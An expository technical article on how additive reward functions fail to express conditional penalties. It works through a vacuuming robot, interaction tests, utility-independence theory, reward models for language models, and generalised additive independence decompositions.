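# Representing Conditional Penalties in Additive and Multi-Objective Reward Models

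## Rewards built from parts, and penalties that apply only sometimes

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot, a game player or a language model, by scoring its actions. Each action receives a number, called the reward, and training shifts the agent's behaviour towards a higher total reward. Designers have to supply the rule that produces these numbers, and most build it from parts, such as a reward for finishing the task and penalties for using energy and making noise.

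A conditional penalty is one that should apply only some of the time, such as a penalty for noise that applies only while someone is asleep. A reward that adds up separate parts cannot always express such a penalty.

### The basic vocabulary

A reward function gives a number to each state of the world together with the action taken in it:

R(s, a) = a number, larger when the outcome is better

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the action is heater on or heater off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within 2 degrees of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions:

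π(a | s) = the probability of taking action a in state s

One policy for the thermostat is to turn the heater on whenever the room is below 70. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, J(π). Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, stress that even a perfect optimiser is only as good as the measure it optimises, so a mistake in R directly affects the behaviour it learns.

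A feature is a measured property of the state or action, such as the noise level in decibels or whether anyone in the house is asleep:

xᵢ = φᵢ(s, a)

An additive reward is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature alone:

R = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each f can be any curve. A noise term might stay at zero up to some level and then fall steeply. The weighted sum is the simplest case, with one fixed price per unit of each feature:

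R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Whether a reward counts as additive depends on which features are used. *CARO* (2026), a paper on a four-legged walking robot, uses a weighted sum of fourteen terms, one of which penalizes foot speed only while the foot touches the ground. This penalty is conditional if "foot speed" and "foot contact" are separate features, but the designers defined a single feature, "foot slip", which makes the penalty an ordinary term in the sum.

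### A robot that vacuums while someone sleeps

Suppose a home robot earns 2 for vacuuming and loses 6 if it vacuums while someone sleeps. There are four cases:

| | Everyone awake | Someone asleep |
|---|---|---|
| Robot idle | 0 | 0 |
| Robot vacuums | 2 | -4 |

The -4 is the reward of 2 for a clean floor minus the penalty of 6 for the noise. The table shows that the right behaviour is to vacuum only when people are awake and sit still otherwise.

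Now try to get there with one term for vacuuming and one term for sleep. The vacuuming term is a single number. If it is positive the robot does better by vacuuming at any hour, and if it is negative the robot never vacuums. The sleep term does not help, because it adds the same amount whether the robot vacuums or not. Say someone is asleep eight hours in twenty-four. Vacuuming round the clock then averages (2/3)(2) + (1/3)(-4) = 0 per hour by the true table, and never vacuuming also averages 0. The right policy averages 4/3. (A single subtraction on the four cells is enough to detect the problem in advance.)

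Real judgements about household robots depend on the scene in this way. For the image collections in *Mind the Context* (2026), people rated from 1 to 5 how appropriate each of nine robot actions, including vacuum cleaning, would be in the pictured scene. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026), a benchmark of 8,707 household decisions, includes a written description of the situation with every image because the picture alone may not show why someone is acting. For example, a person turning off a light might be saving energy or helping a baby outside the picture fall asleep.

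Objectworld, an older grid-world benchmark, has a conditional penalty built in. A position near an object of one colour has a reward of −1, but the reward is +1 if an object of a second colour is also nearby. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rusu, Praturu and colleagues, 2026) uses Objectworld to test ways of recovering rewards from behaviour.

### Why designers add things up anyway

Mostly because a person can work on a sum one number at a time.

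Separate terms make a reward easier to read. A reader of the *CARO* list can tell, without studying the other thirteen terms, that each collision subtracts 1.0 from the reward. However, a weight sets a term's contribution per unit, so it is a poor guide to the term's importance. The torque penalty has a weight of 0.00001, but this weight multiplies a squared torque, which can be large.

The weights of an additive utility are also easier to get from people. *Factored Utility*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, explains that changing one feature of an additive utility has the same value whatever the other features are, so an interviewer can fix the others at any values and ask about that one. For ten yes-or-no features, this means asking for ten weights instead of filling in a table of all 1,024 combinations. The textbook adds that additive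 independence is often a bad assumption. For example, a plane booking and a hotel booking for the same day are worth much more together than apart.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, base their method on the weighted sum. They ask a person to compare two possible outcomes at a time, and each answer rules out some of the possible weights. The number of questions grows only a little faster than the number of features. Ruling out weights this way works only if the reward is linear. They accept that restriction partly because Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell argued in 2000 that any nonlinearity can go into the features.

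Separate written rules are also easier to maintain than human comparison data. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how annotators at OpenAI, when comparing responses to self-harm requests, favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country. Fixing a problem like that in comparison data often means relabelling or collecting new data, whereas with written rules someone can edit the rule.

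Linear rewards are common in self-driving research. Knox and colleagues asked research teams how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight teams that described their process had started from a linear reward, then adjusted the weights or the attributes by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still gives the weighted linear combination as the typical form. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of the papers they reviewed added the terms together, and that none adapted its reward to the driving context. However, the same review lists several papers that switch between reward values according to features of the current state, so the second finding seems to be about wider context, such as the weather or whether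 the car is on city streets or a motorway.

A reward can be built from parts that are easy to understand and still produce a total that makes little sense. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine published rewards that allowed the calculation, seven scored the crash higher. Presumably each weight looked fine on its own and nobody on those teams intended this result.

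### The same problem in language models

With a language model, the prompt takes the place of the state and the whole response takes the place of the action. Usually there is one step and one reward. No instrument measures the quality of an answer, so developers train a second model to score it. This is the reward model:

r(x, y) = the score of response y to prompt x

The training data are mostly comparisons, in which a person or another AI system picks the better of two responses. To get from comparisons to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) states compactly:

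P(A preferred to B, given x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any gap in reward into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%. Someone who judged the home robot by this model would prefer vacuuming to idling 88% of the time when everyone is awake (a gap of 2) and about 2% of the time when someone is asleep (a gap of -4). Only the gap matters, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, so adding 100 to every score would not change the probabilities.

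Most answers are better with more detail. But in some areas of biology or computer security, a sufficiently exact answer could help someone do damage, even though an overview would be harmless. The table above also describes this case if we replace "robot vacuums" with "detailed answer" and "someone asleep" with "dangerous subject".

The condition is harder to locate here than in the house example. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives the example of o3, an OpenAI model that had learned to refuse requests that looked malicious. The model fully answered one wording of a question about pyrotechnics and refused another, although both asked for the same information. The paper's remedy was to base the penalty on the content of the response and rely less on the user's apparent intent.

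Mu and colleagues needed a reward that favors complying when the request is harmless and penalizes it when the policy calls for a refusal. Their reward is a weighted sum of features, added to the score of an ordinary reward model. They compute each feature from the prompt and the response together and use a different list of features for each kind of request, so the features handle the condition and the sum stays simple. The lists have 20 features for requests the model should refuse outright, 23 for those it should decline with some sympathy, and 18 for those it should comply with.

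Sums are also common in rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a grader checks one by one. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) describes the basic version, which multiplies each criterion's score by a positive or negative weight, adds the results and divides by the total of the positive weights. This formula ignores any dependence of one criterion on another.

### Four kinds of condition

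"Only when" can refer to quite different things, and a remedy that suits one may do nothing for another.

The condition may be part of the context or the prompt, as with the sleeping household, in which case it is settled before the agent acts. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) uses the example of a kitchen robot whose distance from the stove is irrelevant when the stove is off and matters more as the stove heats up. The reward here needs access to the context, for instance through a feature that combines stove heat with distance. A rubric can instead drop the criteria that do not apply. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which grades AI-built financial spreadsheets, has 93 criteria that apply to every task and 36 that apply only to some. When one of the 36 is irrelevant, its weight is redistributed among the other criteria in its category.

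Sometimes credit for one property of an action or response depends on another property of the same action or response, and the agent is responsible for both. Such a rule is usually called a gate. Suppose a rubric without a gate gives 5 points for the one essential item and 1 point for each of six extras. A response with all the extras but not the essential item scores 6, and beats a response with only the essential item. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) addresses this by multiplying the sum by zero if the response fails any essential criterion, or only partly meets two or more of them. Similarly, in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026), a four-legged robot learning to walk on two legs gets credit for matching the commanded speed only while it is upright.

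Sometimes a penalty depends on what happened earlier. A second dose of medicine may be harmful only because the first was taken an hour ago, which can't be determined from the second dose alone. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) gives an example in which an agent earns 1 for visiting a coffee machine and then an office. The agent's grid position at the office is the same whether or not it has visited the coffee machine, so no function of position alone can give the right reward. A reward machine supplies the missing memory by moving from one internal state to another as events occur. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes its purpose as keeping just enough memory to turn the problem back into an ordinary one. However, *Reward Machines* (2020) notes that such a machine cannot express a reward that depends on an unlimited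 count of visits to a place.

The vacuuming robot can fall into this category. If its noise wakes the sleeper, the robot receives -4 once, then 2 for every further step of vacuuming because everyone is now awake. After three steps, its total reward equals that of a robot that stayed quiet, and from the fourth step it is higher. The four-cell table is correct for each moment but still rewards waking people up, unless the reward also depends on who was asleep when the noise began.

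Finally, the condition may concern a policy's average behaviour. A bus company may accept late buses as long as they are no more than one in twenty, so no single late bus breaks the rule. Kilometres driven per collision, which Knox and colleagues use to compare driving rewards with human drivers, is also measured over many trips. Changing the features of one trip cannot express a limit on such an average, so the limit has to be a constraint on the whole policy.

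A designer starts by writing down the penalty for each case, then checks whether a sum of the available features can reproduce it. Where it cannot, they add or split features. If nobody can write the condition down, the designer has to get it from human judgements. The next step is to combine the penalty with the rest of the reward, either response by response or as a limit on the whole policy. After training, the designer tests whether the model follows the condition, since a correct reward does not guarantee that it will.

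## Testing whether a sum of separate terms can express the penalty

Once a designer has the four rewards on paper, one line of arithmetic settles whether a sum can reproduce them. Write R(1,1) for the reward when both features are present, R(1,0) when only the first is present, and so on. In an additive reward R(x, y) = f(x) + g(y), switching the first feature on changes the total by f(1) − f(0), whatever the second feature is. The change must therefore be the same with the second feature present as with it absent:

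R(1,1) − R(0,1) = R(1,0) − R(0,0)

Moving everything to one side gives the mixed second difference:

D = R(1,1) − R(1,0) − R(0,1) + R(0,0)

Every additive reward has D = 0. The converse holds too, because any four numbers fit the formula

R(x, y) = R(0,0) + [R(1,0) − R(0,0)]·x + [R(0,1) − R(0,0)]·y + D·xy

and when D is zero the last term vanishes and leaves a sum.

For the home robot, let x be vacuuming and y be sleep. Then D = −4 − 2 − 0 + 0 = −6, so no sum of separate terms can express the penalty. D equals the penalty the designer started with because a penalty that applies only when both features are present is the xy term. A designer who has written "minus 6 if both" therefore doesn't need the test. It is more useful when the numbers come from another source, such as people's ratings, and nobody has said in advance whether they contain a conditional penalty.

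The same formula works for bigger tables. Grabisch (2017), in *Interacting criteria in MultiCriteria Decision Making*, takes two features at a time and holds the rest fixed. A positive D means that the two are worth more together than apart, and a negative D means that they are worth less. A sum can match the table only if D is zero for every pair at every setting of the other features. Vacuuming might bother nobody when the bedroom door is shut, for example, so a designer who checked only that case would find D = 0 and miss the penalty. For ten yes-or-no features, a sum has 11 free numbers (a constant and ten weights) and the full table has 1,024, which leaves 1,013 equations, too many to check by hand. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, recommends looking for a case that breaks the rule and being somewhat reassured if none turns up.

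The test needs the rewards in all four cells. If a lock keeps the robot in its dock whenever someone is asleep, the designer sees only three rewards, and a sum can fit any three. That sum gives vacuuming beside a sleeper a reward of 2, which is wrong by 6, and nobody discovers the error until the lock fails.

### The same condition in terms of lotteries

The arithmetic assumes the four numbers are accurate. People are often unsure of such numbers, so decision theorists state the condition in terms of choices between lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Peter Fishburn complained that nobody had produced a satisfactory definition of this kind, and gave one in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965). Features are additively independent if a person is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each feature, taken on its own, the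 same probabilities.

Two coin tosses show how this applies to the robot:

| | Heads | Tails | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | Vacuums, someone asleep (-4) | Idle, everyone awake (0) | -2 |
| Second lottery | Vacuums, everyone awake (2) | Idle, someone asleep (0) | 1 |

Both lotteries have a 50% chance of vacuuming and a 50% chance of sleep. A sum of separate terms would have the same expected value for both, because that value doesn't depend on which feature values occur together. The actual gap is −3, and in general it is half of D.

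Fishburn proves that if a person maximises expected utility and every combination of feature values can occur, the utility is a sum of separate terms exactly when the person is indifferent between the two lotteries in every such 50-50 pair. In the book's example of income over two years, the first lottery pays either $5,000 in both years or $100,000 in both years. The second lottery pays $5,000 in one year and $100,000 in the other, in an order decided by a coin toss. Both lotteries give the same odds for each year's income, but Fishburn suspected that many people would prefer the second lottery, presumably because it rules out two poor years.

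A utility can fail this test much more mildly than the robot's does. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, describe an agent that assigns a utility of 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being only healthy, 1 to being only wealthy and 0 to being neither. Here D = 5 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 2. A lottery that gives all four outcomes equal chances has an expected utility of 2, while an even chance of both or neither has an expected utility of 2.5, although both lotteries give a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth.

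However, this agent prefers to be healthy whether it is rich or poor. Health is worth 4 to it when rich and 2 when poor, so wealth changes only the size of the benefit. Keeney's *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* (1976) defines two conditions that allow for this. A feature is utility independent of the others if the ranking of lotteries over that feature stays the same at whatever levels the others are fixed. It is preferentially independent if the same holds for the ranking of outcomes that involve no chance. Utility independence implies preferential independence, but not the reverse.

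Utility independence corresponds to a formula in which the other features may stretch or shrink an effect but never flip it:

u(x, others) = f(others) + g(others)·h(x), with g always positive

For health, g is 4 or 2. For vacuuming, g would have to be 2 when everyone is awake and −4 when someone is asleep, which is not possible under the formula.

| Condition | What must not depend on the other features | Health, as wealth varies | Vacuuming, as sleep varies |
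|---|---|---|---|
| Additive independence | The size of the effect | Fails | Fails |
| Utility independence | The ranking of lotteries | Holds | Fails |
| Preferential independence | The ranking of certain outcomes | Holds | Fails |

Preferential independence has several names in the literature. Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, call it conjoint independence, list "strong separability" and "coordinate independence" as alternatives, and trace it to work on consumer demand in the 1940s.

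### What the best available sum does

A designer may still use a sum, or a program may fit one automatically. The best sum usually means the one with the smallest average squared error. When the features vary independently, Grabisch gives a way to find it, which is to start with the overall average and add, for each feature, how much knowing that feature's value changes the average.

Say someone is asleep half the time, and the robot vacuums half the time whether or not anyone is sleeping. The overall average is (0 + 2 + 0 − 4)/4 = −0.5. Vacuuming has an average of −1 and idling an average of 0, so the vacuuming term is −0.5 or +0.5. Waking hours average 1 and sleeping hours average −2, so the sleep term is +1.5 or −1.5. Adding up:

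| | True reward | Best sum | Error of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle, everyone awake | 0 | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| Vacuums, everyone awake | 2 | 0.5 | -1.5 |
| Idle, someone asleep | 0 | -1.5 | -1.5 |
| Vacuums, someone asleep | -4 | -2.5 | +1.5 |

Each cell is off by 1.5, a quarter of the 6 that the sum can't express. No other sum has a smaller worst error. For any sum, the four errors, added and subtracted as in D, total 6, so at least one must be 1.5 or more in size.

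In the fitted column, idling beats vacuuming by 1 at all hours, so the robot never vacuums. Change how often people sleep and the conclusion changes. If someone is asleep a fraction q of the time, the fitted value of vacuuming is

(1 − q)(2) + q(−4) = 2 − 6q

which is positive below q = 1/3 and negative above it.

| Share of time someone is asleep | Fitted value of vacuuming | What the robot does | Its average reward | Average under the right policy |
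|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | Always vacuums | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 25% | 0.5 | Always vacuums | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 50% | -1 | Never vacuums | 0 | 1.0 |
| 80% | -2.8 | Never vacuums | 0 | 0.4 |

So the sum either over-restricts, banning vacuuming when it would do no harm, or under-enforces, allowing it when it does harm. Compared with the right policy, over-restriction loses 2(1 − q) reward per hour, and under-enforcement loses 4q. The best sum is the one with the smaller loss. This minimizes the average loss, but in a home where someone sleeps six hours a day, the robot vacuums through all six.

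The value 2 − 6q averages two situations and describes neither. Statisticians object for the same reason to averaging a treatment effect over people who differ in some fixed trait. *Interpretation of Interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) cites a study in which men who drank six or more cups of coffee a week had about a third of the Parkinson's risk of men who drank none, while women showed no clear difference. The paper calls the average risk for men and women combined meaningless.

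The calculation so far assumed that the robot vacuums equally often whether or not anyone is asleep. The result is worse when the data come from a robot that already behaves well. If someone is asleep for 50 of 100 hours, such a robot might vacuum for 25 of the waking hours and one of the sleeping hours. Least squares weights the effect of vacuuming in each situation by how much the robot's behaviour varied there, giving weights of 12.5 for waking hours and 0.98 for sleeping hours. The fitted value of vacuuming is then (12.5 × 2 − 0.98 × 4)/13.48, or about 1.6, compared with −1 when vacuuming was independent of sleep and the amount of sleep was the same. A sum fitted to this robot's data therefore assigns vacuuming a positive value even when someone is asleep, because the data contain hardly any examples of the harm.

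The sleep term, which the designer added to protect sleepers, can also reward a robot for waking them. The true table gives 0 for idling whether or not anyone is asleep, but the best sum gives 1.5 when everyone is awake and −1.5 when someone is asleep. This makes no difference to a robot that has no influence over who sleeps. A robot that can wake people loses 1 by making noise for an hour instead of idling, but gains 3 for every later hour they stay awake.

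### When a change of scale helps

Sometimes a sum fails only because of the scale used to measure the outcome. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with a 100 km drive. Increasing speed from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while increasing it from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14. The starting speed and the 10 km/h increase therefore interact when the outcome is measured as travel time, but not when it is measured as speed.

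An interaction is removable if some increasing rescaling of the outcome turns it into a sum. An increasing rescaling leaves every ranking intact, so for a designer who only cares which outcome ranks higher, it costs nothing. The healthy and wealthy agent is a case where this works. Add 1 to each of its utilities and they become 6, 3, 2 and 1, which is a product: a factor of 3 for health times a factor of 2 for wealth. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so

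log(u + 1) = (log 3 if healthy) + (log 2 if wealthy)

ranks all four outcomes exactly as the original does, with one term per feature.

The factors have to be positive, because a negative factor reverses the effect of everything it multiplies. According to *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications*, when utility has no upper or lower bound, the standard multi-feature formulas either are plain sums or reverse preferences over some features. Designers who multiply a safety score by a helpfulness score need to watch for the same reversal.

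Matching the ranking does not guarantee the same behaviour, because training maximises expected reward, which depends on the sizes of the numbers. For example, an agent might have to choose between certain health without wealth and a coin toss between having both and having neither. On the original scale, the certain outcome is worth 2 and the coin toss 2.5, so the agent should take the toss. On the natural log scale, these values become 1.10 and 0.90, so it should refuse. The Bradley-Terry model also predicts different human choices on the two scales, with people picking "both" over "only healthy" 95% of the time under the original utilities and 67% under the log version.

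Fishburn notes that an additive utility can represent a ranking even when the original utility is not additive. Ordinal additivity is a property of the ranking alone, while cardinal additivity depends on the sizes of the utilities. Ordinal additivity is enough for a designer who picks the best of several known outcomes. Training a policy whose actions have uncertain results requires cardinal additivity, which the mixed second difference tests for.

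The right scale depends on what the numbers are used for. Berrington de González and Cox discuss a study in which the risk of lung cancer was 10.2 times as high with asbestos exposure, 21.7 times with smoking and 43.1 times with both, compared with neither. If the risks multiplied, the last figure would be about 221. If they added, it would be about 31, and the data were statistically consistent with that. The investigators wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed special help to stop smoking. That question is about numbers of cases, so the additive scale was the relevant one. A reward is used to calculate an expected total, and that use determines its scale.

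Rating scales can easily cause false alarms. On a 1-to-5 scale like the one in *Mind the Context*, a robot action that already scores 1 cannot score lower, so a second problem doesn't change the rating. The four ratings then have a nonzero D even if the rater thinks the two problems' penalties add up. People seldom consider that the scale may be responsible for an interaction. Wagenmakers and colleagues showed 100 people, mostly psychology students and faculty, a graph of an interaction that rescaling could have removed, and only four recognised this.

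Rescaling the rewards can hardly ever remove a conditional penalty in the strict sense. Suppose the penalty for vacuuming beside a sleeper is only 1, so that idling and vacuuming earn the robot 0 and 2 when everyone is awake, and 0 and 1 when someone is asleep. Any increasing rescaling keeps the two idle rewards equal and the two vacuuming rewards unequal, so none can turn the reward into a sum of separate terms for action and sleep. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such cases "borderline nonremovable" because it is hard to establish from experimental data that an effect is exactly zero. That difficulty doesn't arise when a designer sets the effect to zero.

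The robot with the milder penalty would still behave correctly under a sum, though. It can't control whether the household is awake, so it only chooses between vacuuming and idling, and vacuuming scores higher by 2 if the household is awake and by 1 if it is asleep. When the agent can't affect the condition, a sum gives the right choices as long as the actions rank the same whether or not the condition holds.

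### When the condition reverses the choice

With the original penalty of 6, vacuuming ranks above idling while everyone is awake and below it while someone sleeps. An increasing rescaling preserves both rankings, but a sum of separate terms can match only one. Berrington de González and Cox make the equivalent point about medicine, that no transformation of the measurement will remove the interaction if a treatment helps men and harms women on average. They describe a form of hormone therapy that was associated with a 54% higher risk of endometrial cancer in women of normal weight or below and a 33% lower risk in obese women.

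Preferential independence fails here, as it does with menus. Grabisch points out that people tend to prefer red wine to white with meat, and white to red with fish. Because the preference depends on the dish, red wine has no single value to put into the sum.

Some reversals are harder to spot, because every feature looks well behaved on its own. Grabisch asks how a school might rank four students:

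| Subject | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Physics | 90 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Languages | 60 | 90 | 60 | 90 |

It would not be strange to prefer A to B and D to C. For a student who is weak at mathematics, the physics mark offers some reassurance about scientific ability. For one who is strong at mathematics, the school may care more about languages. Now try a sum. A and B have the same mathematics mark, so that term drops out, and preferring A requires

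physics(90) + languages(60) > physics(60) + languages(90)

C and D also share a mathematics mark, and preferring D requires the opposite inequality. The two inequalities cannot both hold, whatever curves the designer chooses for the three subjects.

Preferential independence has to hold for groups of features as well as for each feature separately. In this example, a higher mark in any single subject can still always be better, so varying one subject at a time would not reveal the problem. The reversal appears only in the trade-off between physics and languages. One solution, known as generalised additive independence, is to let some terms depend on a small group of subjects.

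A sum may not exist even when there are no reversals. Fishburn gives a counterexample with two features, a taking the values 1, 2 or 3 and b taking the values 1, 3 or 5, ranked by ab + aᵇ. More of either feature is always better, so preferential independence holds. But (2, 1) ties with (1, 3) at 4, and (1, 5) ties with (3, 1) at 6. If a sum existed, adding these two equations and cancelling would force (2, 5) to tie with (3, 3), but their scores are 42 and 36. Two features with continuous values therefore need to meet a further requirement, the Reidemeister condition, which rules out such inconsistencies. Qin and Rommeswinkel (2017), in *Conditionally additive utility representations*, note that with three or more features this condition normally follows from independence and continuity. With two yes-or-no features, the table is too small to contain the inconsistency.

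### Terms that depend only on the prompt

In a language model, the prompt is fixed before the model writes anything, so a condition on the prompt resembles a sleeper whom the robot can't wake. Suppose a developer builds the reward from a term for the prompt and a term for the response:

r(x, y) = g(x) + h(y)

Here g might be a large negative number for prompts about dangerous subjects, and h might measure how detailed the answer is. Compare two responses A and B to the same prompt:

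r(x, A) − r(x, B) = h(A) − h(B)

However large the prompt term g is, it cancels from the reward gap between two responses to the same prompt. Bradley-Terry predictions depend only on this gap, so comparison data contain no information about g. The term also doesn't affect which policy reinforcement learning favours. The prompts come from users or a dataset, so g adds the same amount to every policy's expected reward.

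A condition on the prompt can therefore affect the model's behaviour only through an interaction, meaning a part of the reward that depends on the prompt and the response together. Mu and colleagues computed their features from both. A neural reward model that reads both at once can also contain such an interaction, but whether a particular model does has to be measured. A danger score computed from the prompt alone and added to a separate quality score for the response does not affect the model's behaviour, even though it looks like a safety penalty.

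Fitting h alone to people's comparisons leads to the same two mistakes as before, but the break-even point moves. With the robot's numbers, people prefer a detailed answer to an overview 88% of the time on harmless prompts and 2% of the time on dangerous ones. The additive model can fit only one gap in reward between the two answers, so the best fit reproduces the overall share. If 10% of the prompts are dangerous, that share is 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 2%, or about 79%. The fitted model then predicts that people prefer the detailed answer 79% of the time on dangerous prompts too, when the true figure is 2%.

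The model fitted to comparisons keeps favouring detail until about 44% of the prompts are dangerous, whereas the least-squares fit to the rewards switched at one third. A comparison records which answer someone preferred but not how strongly, so a severe harm counts for little more than a moderate one. Raising the penalty from 6 to 60 would lower the least-squares threshold to one prompt in thirty, but would lower the threshold with comparisons only from 44% to 43%.

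## Refining the features so that a sum can express it

The home robot's reward needs one extra feature. As before, let x be 1 when the robot vacuums and y be 1 when someone is asleep. Now let z be 1 only when both are true, so that z = xy. Then

R = 2x + 0y − 6z

matches all four cells of the original table, including 2 − 6 = −4 for vacuuming beside a sleeper. Because z equals two other features multiplied together, it is a product feature, and with it on the list the reward is a weighted sum again.

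Refining the features changes only the list being summed, and with a long enough list a sum can express any reward. Suppose a designer gives every complete combination of yes-or-no features its own indicator, which is 1 for that combination and 0 for all others. Exactly one indicator is 1 at any time, so if each weight is set to the reward for its combination, the sum always equals the intended reward.

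Products are just as general as these indicators and usually need fewer terms. Labreuche and Grabisch (2018), in *Using multiple reference levels in Multi-Criteria Decision Aid*, use a standard formula for the weights, the Möbius transform:

m(A) = Σ (−1)^(|A| − |B|) · R(B), summed over every subset B of the group A

Here R(B) is the reward when exactly the features in B are present. For a pair, m is the mixed second difference. For a triple it combines eight rewards. Say vacuuming disturbs nobody when the bedroom door is shut, and let d be 1 when it is. The weight on all three features together is 2 + 4 − 2 − 0 + 2 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 6, which cancels the penalty:

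R = 2x − 6xy + 6xyd

If the designer uses a feature o that is 1 when the door is open, instead of one that is 1 when it is shut, the reward simplifies to R = 2x − 6xyo. With a microphone by the bed, a single feature for "a sleeper can hear the vacuum" would replace the product terms.

### How fast the list grows

For twenty yes-or-no features the counts are:

| Terms included | Added | Total |
|---|---|---|
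| A constant and the single features | 21 | 21 |
| Every pair | 190 | 211 |
| Every triple | 1,140 | 1,351 |
| Everything up to all twenty together | 1,047,225 | 1,048,576 |

*On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2016) relates the size of the terms a reward needs to how its differences vary. Terms of at most two features are enough exactly when each pair's mixed second difference stays the same at every setting of the other features. The bedroom door breaks this condition, since the mixed second difference for vacuuming and sleep is −6 with the door open and 0 with it shut.

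Few designers need all 190 pairs, though, because the features in most pairs don't interact. A designer who knows which ones do can leave out the rest.

### Terms over small groups of features

Fishburn (1967), in *Interdependence and Additivity in Multivariate, Unidimensional Expected Utility Theory*, proposed a form between the plain sum and the full table. Fishburn's own name for it was "interdependent value additivity", but the literature on AI mostly uses Bacchus and Grove's name, generalised additive independence, or GAI. The reward is a sum of terms, each depending on a small group of features:

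R(x) = u₁(features in group 1) + u₂(features in group 2) + … + uₘ(features in group m)

The groups may overlap. The reward is an ordinary additive one if each group contains a single feature, and it is the full table if one group contains them all.

A person's preferences have this form exactly when they are indifferent between any two lotteries that give each group of features the same joint probabilities. The two coin tosses in the previous section gave vacuuming and sleep the same separate probabilities but different joint ones, so a GAI reward that groups vacuuming with sleep can value the two tosses differently.

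Suppose the robot also controls a lamp. Idling with the lamp off scores 0, and the other actions add the following:

| | Everyone awake | Someone asleep |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuuming | 2 | -4 |
| Lamp on | 1 | -2 |

Doing both the vacuuming and the lamp scores 3 when everyone is awake and −6 when someone is asleep. In each case, the vacuuming and the lamp contribute separately to the reward. This is conditional additive independence, and Bacchus and Grove show that it holds exactly when the reward has the form f(vacuuming, sleep) + g(sleep, lamp).

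They also show how to find the groups by drawing a graph. Each feature is a dot, and a line joins two dots unless those features are conditionally independent given all the rest. The robot's graph is a chain from vacuuming to sleep to lamp. The groups are the graph's maximal cliques, meaning sets of dots that are all joined to one another and to which no other dot can be added without breaking that rule. For the robot, these are {vacuuming, sleep} and {sleep, lamp}.

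The graph can miss some structure. If a reward has the form f(x, y) + g(y, z) + h(x, z), every dot is joined to every other, so the graph suggests one table over all three features. With ten values per feature, that table has 1,000 entries, while three tables over pairs have 300 in total. GAI includes such rewards, but Bacchus and Grove doubt that anyone could discover the three-pair form directly, and they expect conditional independence to remain more practical to look for.

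Gonzales and Perny, in *GAI Networks for Decision Making under Certainty*, draw the groups themselves as nodes and label each link with the features the two groups share. The robot's network is

{vacuuming, sleep} — sleep — {sleep, lamp}

Fixing the shared feature lets us solve each group separately to find the best outcome. If someone is asleep, the best choices are to idle and leave the lamp off, for a total of 0. If everyone is awake, the best choices are to vacuum and switch the lamp on, for a total of 3. Listing all eight outcomes would be just as easy here, but Gonzales and Perny's example has eight features with 1,440 combinations, and its six tables hold only 37 numbers. If the home robot had ten activities that each interacted only with sleep, the reward would need 22 weights, compared with 2,048 entries in the full table.

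### Getting the numbers from people

Reading a single GAI term on its own is risky because value can "flow" between two terms through a feature they share (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012, *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*). For example, adding 5 to both sleeping cells of the robot's vacuuming term and subtracting 5 from both sleeping cells of its lamp term leaves every total the same. But the vacuuming term now gives 1 for vacuuming beside a sleeper and 0 for idling while everyone is awake, so someone checking that term alone might conclude that the robot gets a bonus for disturbing people. They should instead compare vacuuming with idling while someone is asleep, where vacuuming still scores 4 less.

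One remedy is to pick a default outcome and measure each term from there. If the default is idling with everyone awake and the lamp off, this recovers the original numbers. But the method doesn't always produce sensible terms. Grabisch and Labreuche take the utility x₂ + x₁x₃ + max(x₁, x₂), which never falls when a feature rises, and show that the method gives it a term that can, −min(x₁, x₂). They prove that if a utility never falls when a feature rises, and each of its terms involves at most two features, it can be rewritten so that none of its terms falls either. The home robot doesn't meet the first condition, since vacuuming is good or bad depending on who is asleep.

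Braziunas and Boutilier's method asks mostly about a few features at a time. For each term, the interviewer holds fixed any outside features that share a term with its features, and leaves out the rest. For the vacuuming term, this means keeping the lamp off. The interviewer then offers a choice between idling while everyone is awake (worth 0) and a gamble that gives vacuuming while everyone is awake (worth 2) with probability p and vacuuming beside a sleeper (worth −4) otherwise. The person is indifferent when

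2p − 4(1 − p) = 0, so p = 2/3

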